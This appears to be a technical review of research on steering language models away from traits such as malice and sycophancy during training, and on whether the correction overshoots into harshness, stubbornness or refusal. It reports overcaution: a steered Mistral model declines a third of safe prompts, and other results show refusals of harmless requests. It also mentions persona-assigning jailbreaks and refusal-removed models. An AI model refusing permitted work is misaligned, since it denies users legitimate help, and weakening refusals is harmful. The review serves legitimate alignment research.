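The effect of steering against malice is harder to predict. Anger, probably the closest of the emotions to malice, is unpleasant and high in arousal. Steering away from it would lower arousal, which increased refusals in the experiments, but also make valence more positive, which reduced refusals on XSTest from 8% to 2%. The net effect would depend on how much of each the malice vector contains. The experiments also involved no fine-tuning, so they can't show what effect remains when a vector is applied only during training.

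### What studies of preventative steering have measured

In the closest test, Kaczér and colleagues added a malice vector at a coefficient of 5 while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the four harmful datasets. On average, this reduced misaligned answers to general questions by 96.6%. In the training on bad medical advice, for example, adding the vector cut misaligned answers from 19.8% to 0.2% and incoherent ones from 11.2% to 1.9%.

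A polite refusal would probably count as a success in this test, because an answer counted as misaligned only if a judge gave it a low score for alignment and a reasonable score for coherence. The results therefore don't show whether some of the answers not counted as misaligned were needless refusals.

Other results make blanket refusal unlikely. When the researchers used the same vector while teaching the model to answer questions about texts in Faroese, it answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 41.6% without steering. A model that refused everything would have scored zero. But questions about Faroese texts rarely look dangerous, so the model might still refuse harmless requests that do, like the one about the prop knife.

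Preventative steering did much worse in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 66.3% to 90.7% with ordinary training, but fell to 38.3% when the researchers added the malice vector at a coefficient of 5. The steering damaged unrelated behaviour, but the researchers measured only correct answers, so the result doesn't show whether any of the drop came from refusals rather than mistakes.

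Grant and colleagues didn't measure refusals either, but they print one suggestive example. When they asked their steered model how it handles conflicts between groups of people, the least malicious of its ten answers was ordinary advice about power and differing values, with no refusal. One answer to a harmless-sounding question is weak evidence of how the model treats requests that look harmful.

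*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found that steering trained models towards a compliant persona sharply reduced their refusals of harmful requests. This is some reason to expect that steering against malice during training could also affect refusals by changing the model's persona. But the compliant persona is not the same as malice, and the experiment did not test steering in the opposite direction.

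As with hallucination vectors, the direction of any overshoot probably depends on whether the malicious answers were contrasted with helpful replies or with refusals. Testing this would require fine-tuning models with both kinds of vector and then giving them harmless requests that look harmful. Preventative steering with a malice vector is not common in commercial training, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which may be why nobody has published such a test.

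## Does a model represent the opposite of a trait as a disposition of its own?

Language models probably do represent the opposites of some traits as dispositions of their own. Warmth and hostility seem to be two ends of one scale in both models' activations and their behaviour, so a model pushed far enough from one could end up at the other. There is much less evidence that sycophancy or making things up has a coherent opposite. The most direct test of whether training moves models in opposite directions found no sign of this, but the test covered only one model.

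### Three claims about opposites

Someone who says that a trait vector has an opposite could mean any of three things:

- The vector has a negative. Every vector does, so this tells us nothing about the model.
- Moving the activations in the negative direction makes the model behave in the opposite way.
- The model has learned the opposite as a disposition, meaning a set of behaviours that tend to occur together in many situations.

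A trait's vector has a negative even if the trait has no opposite. For example, subtracting the vector for speaking Spanish that Grant and colleagues used would presumably make Spanish less likely, but no language is the opposite of Spanish, so the model has no opposite disposition to learn.

If a model represents harshness as a disposition of its own, pushing it past neutral on flattery might also make it spiteful or uncaring in conversations where flattery is not an issue. If it represents harshness only as the absence of flattery, pushing harder would remove whatever flattery remains and then start to damage the model's text.

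### Subtracting a vector often reverses the behaviour

There is good evidence that subtracting a behaviour's steering vector has roughly the reverse effect of adding it, at least for moderate steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three open models. They steered the models after training, at five strengths from negative to positive, within a range that kept the text coherent. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours. Depending on the model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The scores mostly changed linearly with steering strength.

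About 64% of the variation in side effects fell along a single scale, from brief to elaborate answers. Some apparent opposites may therefore mostly reflect brevity. For example, a model that seems colder after steering may only be giving shorter answers.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered models along the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. The table shows how strongly Llama-3-8B-Instruct expressed each trait, on a scale from 1 to 5.

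| Trait | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Openness | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Neuroticism (anxiety and moodiness) | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The unsteered model was already very agreeable and rarely anxious, so it had far more room to move towards hostility and anxiety than away from them.

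A score of 1 means only that the trait is absent, but the printed answers suggest more than that. When asked about a friend who arrived late to help with a move, the unsteered model expressed a little frustration but said it was glad he had come. With agreeableness subtracted, it complained angrily and said it should never have trusted him. The second answer is actively hostile, though a few examples can't show how consistent this hostility is.

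### How the contrasting answers shape the vector

The hostility may come partly from how Bhandari and colleagues built the vector. They subtracted the model's average activation on disagreeable answers from its average on agreeable ones. Subtracting this vector therefore removes what is typical of agreeable answers and adds what is typical of disagreeable ones. Subtracting a vector built by comparing agreeable answers with neutral ones would not necessarily add what is typical of disagreeable answers.

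Let *t*, *n* and *o* be the average activations on answers that show the trait, are neutral, and show its opposite. Then:

*t* − *o* = (*t* − *n*) + (*n* − *o*)

If neutral lies on the straight line between the two extremes, *t* − *n* and *t* − *o* point the same way and differ only in length. Otherwise they point in different directions.

Suppose flattering answers average (4, 0), neutral ones (0, 0) and harsh ones (0, 3). Subtracting the neutral average from the flattering one gives (4, 0), while subtracting the harsh average gives (4, −3). The cosine between these vectors is 0.8, so they look similar, but they have different effects on a neutral model:

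- Subtracting (4, 0) moves the model to (−4, 0). The second number, which is all that separates harsh answers from neutral ones here, stays the same.
- Subtracting (4, −3) moves the model to (−4, 3), so it picks up the harshness.

In the toy model of preventative steering, an overshoot leaves the trained model shifted in the opposite direction to the vector the developer added. The model should therefore be more likely to become harsh if the developer built that vector by contrasting flattering answers with harsh ones rather than with neutral ones. No published study appears to have tested this.

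It isn't always clear whether researchers contrasted a trait with its opposite or with neutral behavior. Grant and colleagues call their contrasting answers "anti-trait" in the main text and neutral in the appendix. Both descriptions are reasonable for malice, because the contrasting answers were helpful, which is normal for a chatbot and also the opposite of malicious.

### Trying to locate neutral

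Neither kind of vector shows where neutral is, because each is a difference between average activations. Adding the same amount to every activation would move all three averages but leave the differences unchanged.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, propose a way to place a model between the two extremes. They prompt it to show a trait, to avoid the trait, and to answer without either instruction. They then measure how far along the line between the two extremes the uninstructed answers fall:

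position = (*n* − *o*) · (*t* − *o*) / |*t* − *o*|²

A position of 0 matches the answers that avoid the trait, and 1 matches those that show it. Finally, they convert the position into a score by interpolating between the scores that a judge model gave the two extremes.

In the flattery example, the position is 9/25, or 0.36. If the judge gave the harsh answers 5 and the flattering ones 95, the neutral answers would score 5 + 0.36 × 90 = 37.4. But the neutral answers are 2.4 units away from the line, and the score doesn't reflect that distance. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

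The method's scores changed much less than scores from personality questionnaires when the wording of the prompts varied. But stable scores can still be wrong. Llama-3-8B scored 32 for neuroticism with this method, but only 12 when the judge rated its ordinary answers directly.

The method also locates the model's default behaviour, which may not be the behaviour a developer wants. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 93 for agreeableness, which puts its default close to the agreeable extreme but doesn't show whether it is too agreeable. The method also couldn't detect a large overshoot, because it changes any position below 0 to 0. A model far beyond the disagreeable examples would appear level with them.

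The researchers' theory also shows why a reversal might hold only for small steps. They assume that a step of size *s* against a trait lowers its score by *a* · *s*, with an error of up to *L* · *s*². If *a* = 1 and *L* = 0.1, a step of 2 lowers the score by between 1.6 and 2.4. A step of 10 lowers it by between 0 and 20, so the theory no longer guarantees any reduction. The assumption can fail even for small steps, as it does with inverted vectors, which suppress a trait when a developer adds them.

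### Evidence that some traits have two ends

If a model organises traits into opposites, vectors for opposed traits should point in roughly opposite directions. Bhandari and colleagues found that the neuroticism vector had negative cosines with the vectors for agreeableness (−0.554), openness (−0.479), extraversion (−0.456) and conscientiousness (−0.411).

These numbers are weaker evidence of opposites than they appear. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits named after its undesirable end. If it were replaced with emotional stability, its cosines with the other four traits would change sign, and all ten cosines among the five traits would be positive. The vectors may therefore share a general direction from unpleasant to pleasant personality. The cosine between neuroticism and agreeableness, −0.554, is also far from −1, so the two are not simply opposites.

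The overlap suggests that subtracting one good trait can produce faults associated with another. When Bhandari and colleagues subtracted conscientiousness, the model proposed copying an essay from the internet, which is careless, but it also wrote "My brain hurts!" and predicted that it would fail. The expressions of distress are consistent with the negative cosine between conscientiousness and neuroticism.

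In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared many more traits with human judgements. They started from an online quiz in which more than three million people had rated fictional characters on scales such as joyful–miserable. For each scale, they had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play characters from both ends and subtracted the average activation for one end from the average for the other, which gave them 385 vectors.

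They then checked whether scales that go together in the human ratings also go together in the model. The correlation between the two sets of relationships was 0.77, and still 0.71 after they removed comparisons between near-synonyms. The best matches included empath–psychopath, mad–glad and bitter–sweet. The model's two main dimensions were intellectual competence and social warmth, and the warmth dimension separated kind, cheerful traits from cruel, gloomy ones. This fits the direction from unpleasant to pleasant emotions that Sun and colleagues found in Llama.

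The method gives every scale two ends, whether or not they are true opposites. Even the Coke–Pepsi scale produced a vector, although it matched the human ratings poorly. Better evidence comes from quotations from 256 other characters, which the researchers did not use to build the vectors. They measured where the activations for these quotations lay on each scale. The resulting profiles correlated positively with human ratings for 95% of the characters, but the median correlation was only 0.33.

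Some of the errors matter for telling plain answers from harsh ones. Little John, Robin Hood's companion, speaks bluntly. People rated him as warm, but the model's activations placed him towards the cold, self-interested end. Reducing flattery may make a model blunter, and a measure based on these vectors could mistake that bluntness for coldness.

Geng and colleagues did not steer the model, so their results show that it represents these differences between characters, but not that it has the dispositions itself. For example, a model can represent a character in a novel as a psychopath without tending to behave like one.

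### Behaviours that rise and fall together

Evidence about dispositions has to come from behaviour. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen 24 traits one at a time in three models, using system prompts, example answers, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each time, they scored the altered model on all 24 traits. They then applied factor analysis, which finds groups of scores that change together, to 19 of the traits.

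| Group | Scores that rise together | Scores that fall as the others rise |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | – |
| Care | Agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | – |

Nearly the same groups appeared in all three models. The second group looks like a disposition with an opposite, because models that became more caring usually also became less punitive and spiteful.

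Sycophancy belongs to a different group. Making a model less sycophantic might therefore make it less grandiose without making it less caring. But only 21 of the 237 successful attempts tried to lower a trait, so the groups mostly show what happens when traits increase.

### Training changes that do not point in opposite directions

Hunter and colleagues also looked for opposites in how training changes activations. They used an earlier version of their dataset and a single model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of 24 traits, gave each copy 50 neutral prompts, and measured how far its average activation had moved from the original model's.

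All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosines, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. If training for opposed traits moved the model in opposite directions, some of these cosines would be negative.

One reason is that all 24 copies had moved in a common direction. This shared movement, which the researchers call drift, accounted for about half the length of each change. After they removed it, traits that were opposed in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were still no more opposed than random pairs (*p* = 0.68). Only one of six groups of behaviours, empathy, appeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

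This is the strongest evidence against the idea that training moves a model back and forth along lines between opposite dispositions, but it has limits. The opposed pairs came from an earlier factor analysis, and some, such as self-preservation and effort, were not opposites in meaning. Neutral prompts may also fail to bring out a trait that the model shows only when it is relevant. A stronger test would train one copy of the model to be kind and another to be cruel, then compare their activations on prompts where either trait could appear.

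### Why contrast vectors and training changes can disagree

A contrast vector measures the difference between two kinds of answer from the same model, while a training change measures the difference between a model before and after training. The training change therefore includes everything the data taught, such as a new style or answer length.

Suppose training for kindness changes the activations by (3, 1) and training for cruelty changes them by (3, −1). The cosine between the changes is 0.8 because both include the same drift of 3 in the first component. Subtracting the cruelty change from the kindness change gives (0, 2), a contrast vector that contains no drift.

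Drift can't be the whole explanation, because removing it makes the changes in this example exact opposites, which did not happen with Hunter and colleagues' changes. Another possibility is that training adds kindness and cruelty separately. If kindness adds (1, 0) and cruelty adds (0, 1), the changes are at right angles, but the contrast between them, (1, −1), still has kindness at one end and cruelty at the other. The behaviour would also look opposed, because a judge is unlikely to call the same answer both kind and cruel.

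Drift can look like over-correction. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to teach no particular trait, its care for the user fell by 0.34 standard units. It fell by an average of 0.99 across the fine-tuning runs that targeted other traits. The model had drifted back towards its base version, from before chatbot training. A model that becomes colder after training against flattery may therefore have lost some of its earlier training without learning a harsh disposition.

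### Effects that work in only one direction

True opposites should oppose each other whichever one a developer changes. In several experiments, they did not:

| Change | Effect on the other trait | Reverse change | Effect on the first trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the malice vector while training on sycophantic data | Sycophancy falls by 35 points | Steering with the sycophancy vector while training on malicious data | Malice falls by 10 points |
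| Training for honesty and humility | Narcissism falls by 0.59 | Training for narcissism | Honesty and humility falls by 0.08 |
| Steering towards thoroughness | The model admits uncertainty more often | Steering towards admitting uncertainty | Thoroughness falls |

The first row comes from Grant and colleagues, who could predict the result before training from which way the data pushed the activations. The sycophantic data pushed the model away from sycophancy when the malice vector was added, but the malicious data still pushed it slightly towards malice at the steered layer when they added the sycophancy vector.

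Sycophancy fell when the model was steered with the malice vector. If the steering had made the model eager to please, sycophancy should have risen or stayed high. The opposite of malice may still be kindness, but it does not seem to include flattery.

The middle row comes from Hunter and colleagues, who used three models and the same standard units as before. They also found that good traits did not always rise together. Fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and made the models more punitive and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning for certainty, which means stating and defending views confidently, lowered agreeableness by 2.2. A developer who teaches a model to stand firm could make it less pleasant, even if the training examples are polite. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so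 the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The result in the last row, from Ong and colleagues' tests on Gemma-3-4B, isn't unusual. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference in sign. In their tests, cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

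An effect can work in only one direction because the direction that causes a behaviour may differ from the direction that reveals it. Suppose steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and steering towards admitting uncertainty adds (0, 1). Suppose also that thoroughness shows up along (1, −0.5) and admitted uncertainty along (0.5, 1). Multiplying and adding the components gives the effects:

- The thoroughness vector changes admitted uncertainty by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = +0.5.
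- The uncertainty vector changes thoroughness by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5.

Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects. They also estimated, from ordinary text, how activations change between the layer they steered and a later layer. They got the sign right for 68% to 78% of the side effects they predicted to be largest.

### What a vector adds and what it removes

An older study helps explain why the negative of a trait's vector can represent more than the trait's absence. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in the small model Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

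Of the features active on either the corrigible or the contrasting answers, 51.2% were more active on the contrasting ones. Adding the vector therefore strengthens some features and weakens about as many others. Subtracting it does the reverse, so it strengthens the features typical of the contrasting answers.

Their analysis also shows that a sparse autoencoder can make removing a feature look like adding its opposite, because it can't assign negative amounts to features. The corrigibility vector strongly weakened one feature, but the autoencoder assigned that feature zero. It assigned a positive amount to a second feature, which pointed in almost the opposite direction (cosine −0.82) but was rarely active on either kind of answer.

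### Which opposites look coherent

The table gives a judgement for each trait, based on this evidence and on the earlier experiments.

| Steering away from | Possible opposite | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Harshness | Probably a coherent disposition |
| Malice | Kindness | Probably coherent, but chatbots are usually kind already |
| Optimism | Gloom | Plausible, but with little evidence from behaviour |
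| Sycophancy | Contrarianism | Probably only the absence of deference |
| Making things up | Abstention | A separate behaviour |
| Malice | Refusal | A separate behaviour |

The evidence that models represent an opposite trait is strongest for harshness. Caring and punitive behaviour moved in opposite directions in Hunter and colleagues' models, and warmth was one of the two main dimensions that Geng and colleagues found. Subtracting agreeableness produced open hostility in Bhandari and colleagues' example, and subtracting positive emotions made some models harsher. But harshness is the opposite of warmth, so steering against flattery risks making a model harsh only to the extent that the steering vector contains warmth.

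The case that models represent contrarianism as a disposition of its own is much weaker. Models can play contrarian characters, but adding a vector for that role reduced sycophancy in one model, while subtracting it reduced sycophancy in another. If contrarianism were the opposite end of sycophancy, we would expect adding the vector to reduce sycophancy in both.

Personality vectors don't clearly show that the opposite of sycophancy is stubbornness either. In early results from models with at most three billion parameters, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) found in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* that the sycophancy vector was closest to extraversion. The opposite of extraversion is reserve, so subtracting the vector might make a model quieter before it made it argumentative. They haven't tested this by steering. If the vector pointed mainly towards agreeableness,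 its negative would point towards stubbornness, because HEXACO, a six-trait alternative to the Big Five, describes disagreeable people as stubborn and critical of others.

Abstention and refusal seem to be dispositions of their own rather than what results simply from moving away from a trait. A model that stops inventing facts can still state the ones it knows, and a model without malice can still answer a question about prop knives. Models learn to say "I don't know" or "I can't help with that" as responses in their own right, and researchers have found a separate direction for each. The risk of over-correcting toward these responses therefore depends on whether the trait vector contains some of either direction, and cosine similarity may not be enough to tell. In Ong and colleagues' tests, vectors more similar to the refusal vector did not increase refusal more.

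## How can developers stop at neutral?

Researchers have not found a method that reliably stops at neutral, but developers can detect an overshoot by testing for both the trait and its opposite. Several methods limit how far a correction goes. Most aim to restore the model's earlier behaviour, which may not be neutral, and researchers have tried only some of them during fine-tuning.

### Testing for both errors

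A two-sided evaluation tests the behaviour that an overshoot would produce, such as disagreeing or refusing. Because this behaviour is sometimes right, the developer needs some cases where it is appropriate and some where it is not.

| Steering against | Possible overshoot | Case where it is a mistake | Case where it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Disagreeing | The user states a fact correctly | The user states a falsehood |
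| Sycophancy | Keeping an answer | The answer is wrong and the user gives good evidence against it | The answer is right and the user objects without a reason |
| Flattery | Answering without warmth | The user is grieving | The user wants a unit conversion |
| Making things up | Saying "I don't know" | The model knows the answer | The question is about an invented novel |
| Malice | Refusing | The user wants to make a prop knife | The user wants to hurt someone |

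Cases where the model should refuse (the last column) and cases where it should comply (the column before it) need separate scores. A model that always refuses gets a perfect score on the first kind and fails the second, and a model that never refuses does the reverse.

The developer should then compare the steered model with the original model and with a copy fine-tuned on the same data without steering. The copy is needed because fine-tuning alone can change a model, for example by making it colder.

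A single question can also distinguish stubborn, sycophantic and evidence-following answers. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, some questions involve three different answers: the model's own, the user's and the one a passage supports. A stubborn model keeps its own answer, a sycophantic model adopts the user's and a model that follows the evidence gives the passage's. This test uses only questions that the model initially answers correctly, so developers also need a measure that covers wrong first answers, such as Ma and colleagues' updating rate.

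A test should give every model the same limit on reply length, because *Room to Reconsider* found that reply length changes the trade-off between resisting pressure and correcting mistakes. It should also score tone separately because, as *FIGS* notes, a test that grades only correctness will pass a right answer that comes with unearned praise. More cases let the test detect smaller differences. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 100 cases and about 3 points with 1,000.

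### A lower sycophancy rate in a worse model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four models each answer 100 questions and at first get 60 right and 40 wrong. The user then objects to the right answers without a reason and gives good evidence against the wrong ones.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 of 60 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 62 |
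| Fine-tuned, no steering | 36 of 60 (60%) | 32 of 40 (80%) | 56 |
| Fine-tuned, weak steering | 24 of 60 (40%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 66 |
| Fine-tuned, strong steering | 12 of 60 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52 |

Strong steering produces the model with the fewest right answers, because that model ignores nearly all the evidence. A developer who looked only at the first column of results would still choose strong steering, because it cuts the sycophancy rate from 60% to 20%.

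The final column depends on the mix of cases. If more than 70% of the challenges were empty objections to right answers, the strongly steered model would end with more right answers than the original, so the developer needs to check both rates and estimate how often each kind of challenge occurs in use.

### Choosing the steering coefficient

Developers can train the model at several steering coefficients and stop when the trait returns to its baseline, but this method fails if the baseline is far from neutral, and it can also lead to too much steering. In the malice experiments of Grant and colleagues, the malice score was still slightly above baseline at a coefficient of 9, while a coefficient of 3 already suppressed most of the harmless capital letters.

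Grant and colleagues instead set the strength of their defences by what the model could still learn. They chose the smallest set of inoculation prompts that preserved at least half of the undefended model's use of capitals, then chose a coefficient of 2 because it came closest to the same result. They did this to compare the two methods fairly, but a developer could use a similar check. If the model failed to pick up a harmless habit from the training data, the developer would know that the coefficient was blocking too much, though the check would not detect an opposite trait.

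Another guide is the coefficient that gives the lowest loss on the training data, which a developer can find before training. In the toy model, stopping at that coefficient would avoid an overshoot. Grant and colleagues computed 44 loss curves, using two vectors, two datasets and four prompt conditions. In every curve, the total push along the vector changed sign at the minimum, as the mathematics predicts.

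The loss minimum is still not a proven stopping rule. For the malicious data, the minimum was at a coefficient of 0.75, but the defence kept improving up to a coefficient of 9. Stopping at the minimum would have left most of the malice in the model. The loss curve can also be irregular. With the Spanish vector, the loss briefly stopped rising near a coefficient of 2, although steering at that strength blocked the trait.

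These results also do not show that going beyond the minimum is safe, because the researchers did not test for opposite traits. The minimum may be most useful as the starting point for a sweep. The developer can then raise the coefficient in steps, run the two-sided evaluation on each trained model, and stop before the opposite error exceeds a margin set in advance.

In the invented example, suppose the developer accepts an updating rate up to 5 percentage points lower than the 80% reached by fine-tuning without steering. Weak steering passes, at 75%, and strong steering fails. The chosen model then needs a final test on new cases, because the best of several models on one test may have scored highest partly by luck.

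### The smallest change to preference training

A developer can also build the limit into the training objective. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward may favour agreement with false beliefs.

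The researchers look for the model closest to the result of standard training, among all those that agree with false beliefs no more often than the base model:

minimise KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*) subject to agreement under *π* ≤ agreement under the base model

Here *π* stands for the new model's probabilities of giving each answer, and *π*\* stands for the probabilities after standard training. The KL divergence measures how much they differ.

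The solution is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If *m*₁ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and *m*₀ the average for correcting ones, the penalty is:

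*λ* = max(0, (1/*β*) ln(*m*₁/*m*₀))

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time, *β* is 1, and the average multipliers are 2 for agreeing answers and 1 for correcting answers. Standard training raises agreement to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. A penalty of ln 2, about 0.69, halves the multiplier for agreeing answers and returns agreement to 40%. If the reward favoured correction, the penalty would be zero.

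All the agreeing answers lose the same amount of reward, so training still favours the better-written ones among them. This keeps the correction small, because it changes how often the model agrees and leaves the other preferences in place.

In the example, the model still accepts the false belief 40% of the time. The method prevents training from making sycophancy worse, but a developer who wanted neutral behaviour would need a stricter limit.

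The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the model should still agree with users who are right. But the theory treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training it to disagree with false claims could therefore affect how it responds to true ones. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia warn that training could exploit a detector's errors.

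The paper's experiments did not include training a model with this correction. They tested the theory of how sycophancy grows, and public reward models favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's false belief. The paper cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy, but that work used the penalty to choose among several answers from an already trained model. It is unknown whether the smallest correction avoids contrarian or stubborn behaviour after fine-tuning.

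Developers can also reward both sides of the wanted behaviour. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) fine-tunes models using reinforcement learning with a five-part reward that treats giving in to pressure and ignoring evidence as separate faults. Joint training and SMART have a similar aim for sycophancy, as GRAIT does for abstention. The five-part reward reduced sycophancy in all seven models tested, and the tendency to adopt an answer suggested in the prompt fell by 15 to 17 points on a test unlike the training data. The models did not get better at challenging a user's framing or moral assumptions. Lower sycophancy alone also does not show whether the models began to dispute true statements.

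### Changing only low activations

Unlike ordinary steering, activation capping changes an activation only if it crosses a threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chatbots from drifting into other characters during a conversation.

They had three models play 275 roles, and subtracted the average activation in those roles from the average when the model answered as its usual self. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, indicates how closely a model is keeping to its normal character. They then set a minimum position *τ* along it:

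*h*′ = *h* + max(0, *τ* − *h* · *v*) · *v*

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 4, an activation at position 1 along the axis moves up to 4 and one at position 6 stays at 6. Ordinary steering with a shift of 3 would also move the first to 4, but would push the second to 9. Using a threshold could avoid the harm that Im and Li found when they steered answers that were already good.

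The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a large set of ordinary and role-played answers. This was close to the average for the model's ordinary answers, so capping probably changes many normal answers slightly as well as correcting unusual ones.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on finished models, at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a character, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation with a distressed user, the capped Qwen model still offered emotional support and also encouraged the user to have contact with other people.

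The emotional intelligence test and this conversation are some evidence that capping did not make the models cold. The researchers did not report how often the capped models refused harmless requests that look harmful. They also did not use capping during fine-tuning.

A developer could apply the same idea to sycophancy by capping the model's position along a sycophancy vector. Answers below the cap would stay unchanged, so the cap could not push them towards the opposite trait. Choosing the cap is difficult because the model's typical position is not necessarily neutral.

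### Removing what sycophancy shares with updating

If a vector against sycophancy also makes a model less likely to update when it should, a developer can try to remove the part that sycophancy and updating share. Ma and colleagues tested this with their directions for yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. From each direction they removed the part that lay along the other, leaving it at right angles to the other's original direction. *The geometry of yes* used the same calculation to remove positive emotion from approval-seeking. When the cosine between the two original directions is 0.6, which is typical of their models, each keeps 80% of its length. In some layers of Gemma the cosine came close to 1, so almost nothing specific to yielding would be left.

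They steered four finished models at three kinds of location (whole layers, attention heads and neurons) and with three aims (less yielding, more updating or both), which gave 36 settings. They called a setting selective if it improved updating from both reference notes and the user's evidence without increasing yielding.

| Model | Selective settings, original directions | Selective settings, shared part removed |
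|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The total rose from 5 to 10, but most settings still failed, and Gemma's best result came from the original directions. The gains were also small. The test had 120 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the best setting for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points, or about five questions, and updating from the user's evidence rose by 1.5 points, or one question. With changes this small across 36 settings, some settings could count as selective by chance.

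Ma and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and they did not use the altered directions during fine-tuning. A preventative steering vector without the shared part might be less likely to make a model stubborn. But steering at right angles to a direction can still change the behaviour associated with it, so the developer would still need to measure updating.

### A penalty with no reward for overshooting

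In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested a method that limits the correction during training (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). They studied preference training that makes the open model OLMo 3 7B more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic.

The researchers added a penalty whenever the margin by which the model favours the better of two answers depended on the sycophancy vector:

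penalty = *λ* (*g* · *p*)²

The number *p* is the activation's position along the vector, *g* is how fast the margin changes as that position changes, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Because the product is squared, the penalty is lowest when the product is zero, and a reversed dependence is penalised as much as an equally strong original one. Going past zero therefore doesn't reduce the penalty. Preventative steering with a large coefficient differs because the weights have to offset the excess. A margin that doesn't depend on the vector still does not guarantee neutral behaviour.

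The researchers aimed to keep sycophancy at its level before preference training without losing the abilities that the training adds. Their method came close to both goals and also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering did fairly well in the same comparison. Data filtering and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by making the model learn less of everything.

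This part of the study did not test for over-correction. The user tells the model that its answer is wrong, without giving evidence, and the sycophancy rate is the share of answers that change. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score. So the comparison shows that preventative steering can limit sycophancy in preference training, but not whether the model would still change its answer when given good evidence.

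### A test that found over-refusal

Fel and colleagues did test for over-correction in a separate experiment on harmful answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B with its tendency to refuse largely removed. They ran the answers through a frozen copy of each original model and used its activations to compute a harmfulness score that lowered the reward.

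To limit over-refusal, they considered only saved versions of the model that still answered at least 80% of the safe prompts in a selection set from XSTest and kept 95% of the original model's general usefulness. They chose the least harmful of these and tested it on safe prompts not used in the selection. The table compares their method with an earlier one that trains the model directly against a harmfulness classifier. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1.

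| Model and training | Harmfulness | Safe prompts answered, selection set | Safe prompts answered, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, earlier method | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama, original | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama, earlier method | 0.19 | 90% | 86% |
| Llama, frozen-copy reward | 0.01 | 86% | 81% |

The new reward almost eliminated harmful answers, but the share of new safe prompts that Mistral declined rose from 9% to 33%. The 80% limit did not hold on those prompts. Choosing the least harmful version that meets a limit also tends to select one close to that limit, as happened with Mistral. The limit should therefore be stricter than the lowest rate the developer would accept in use.

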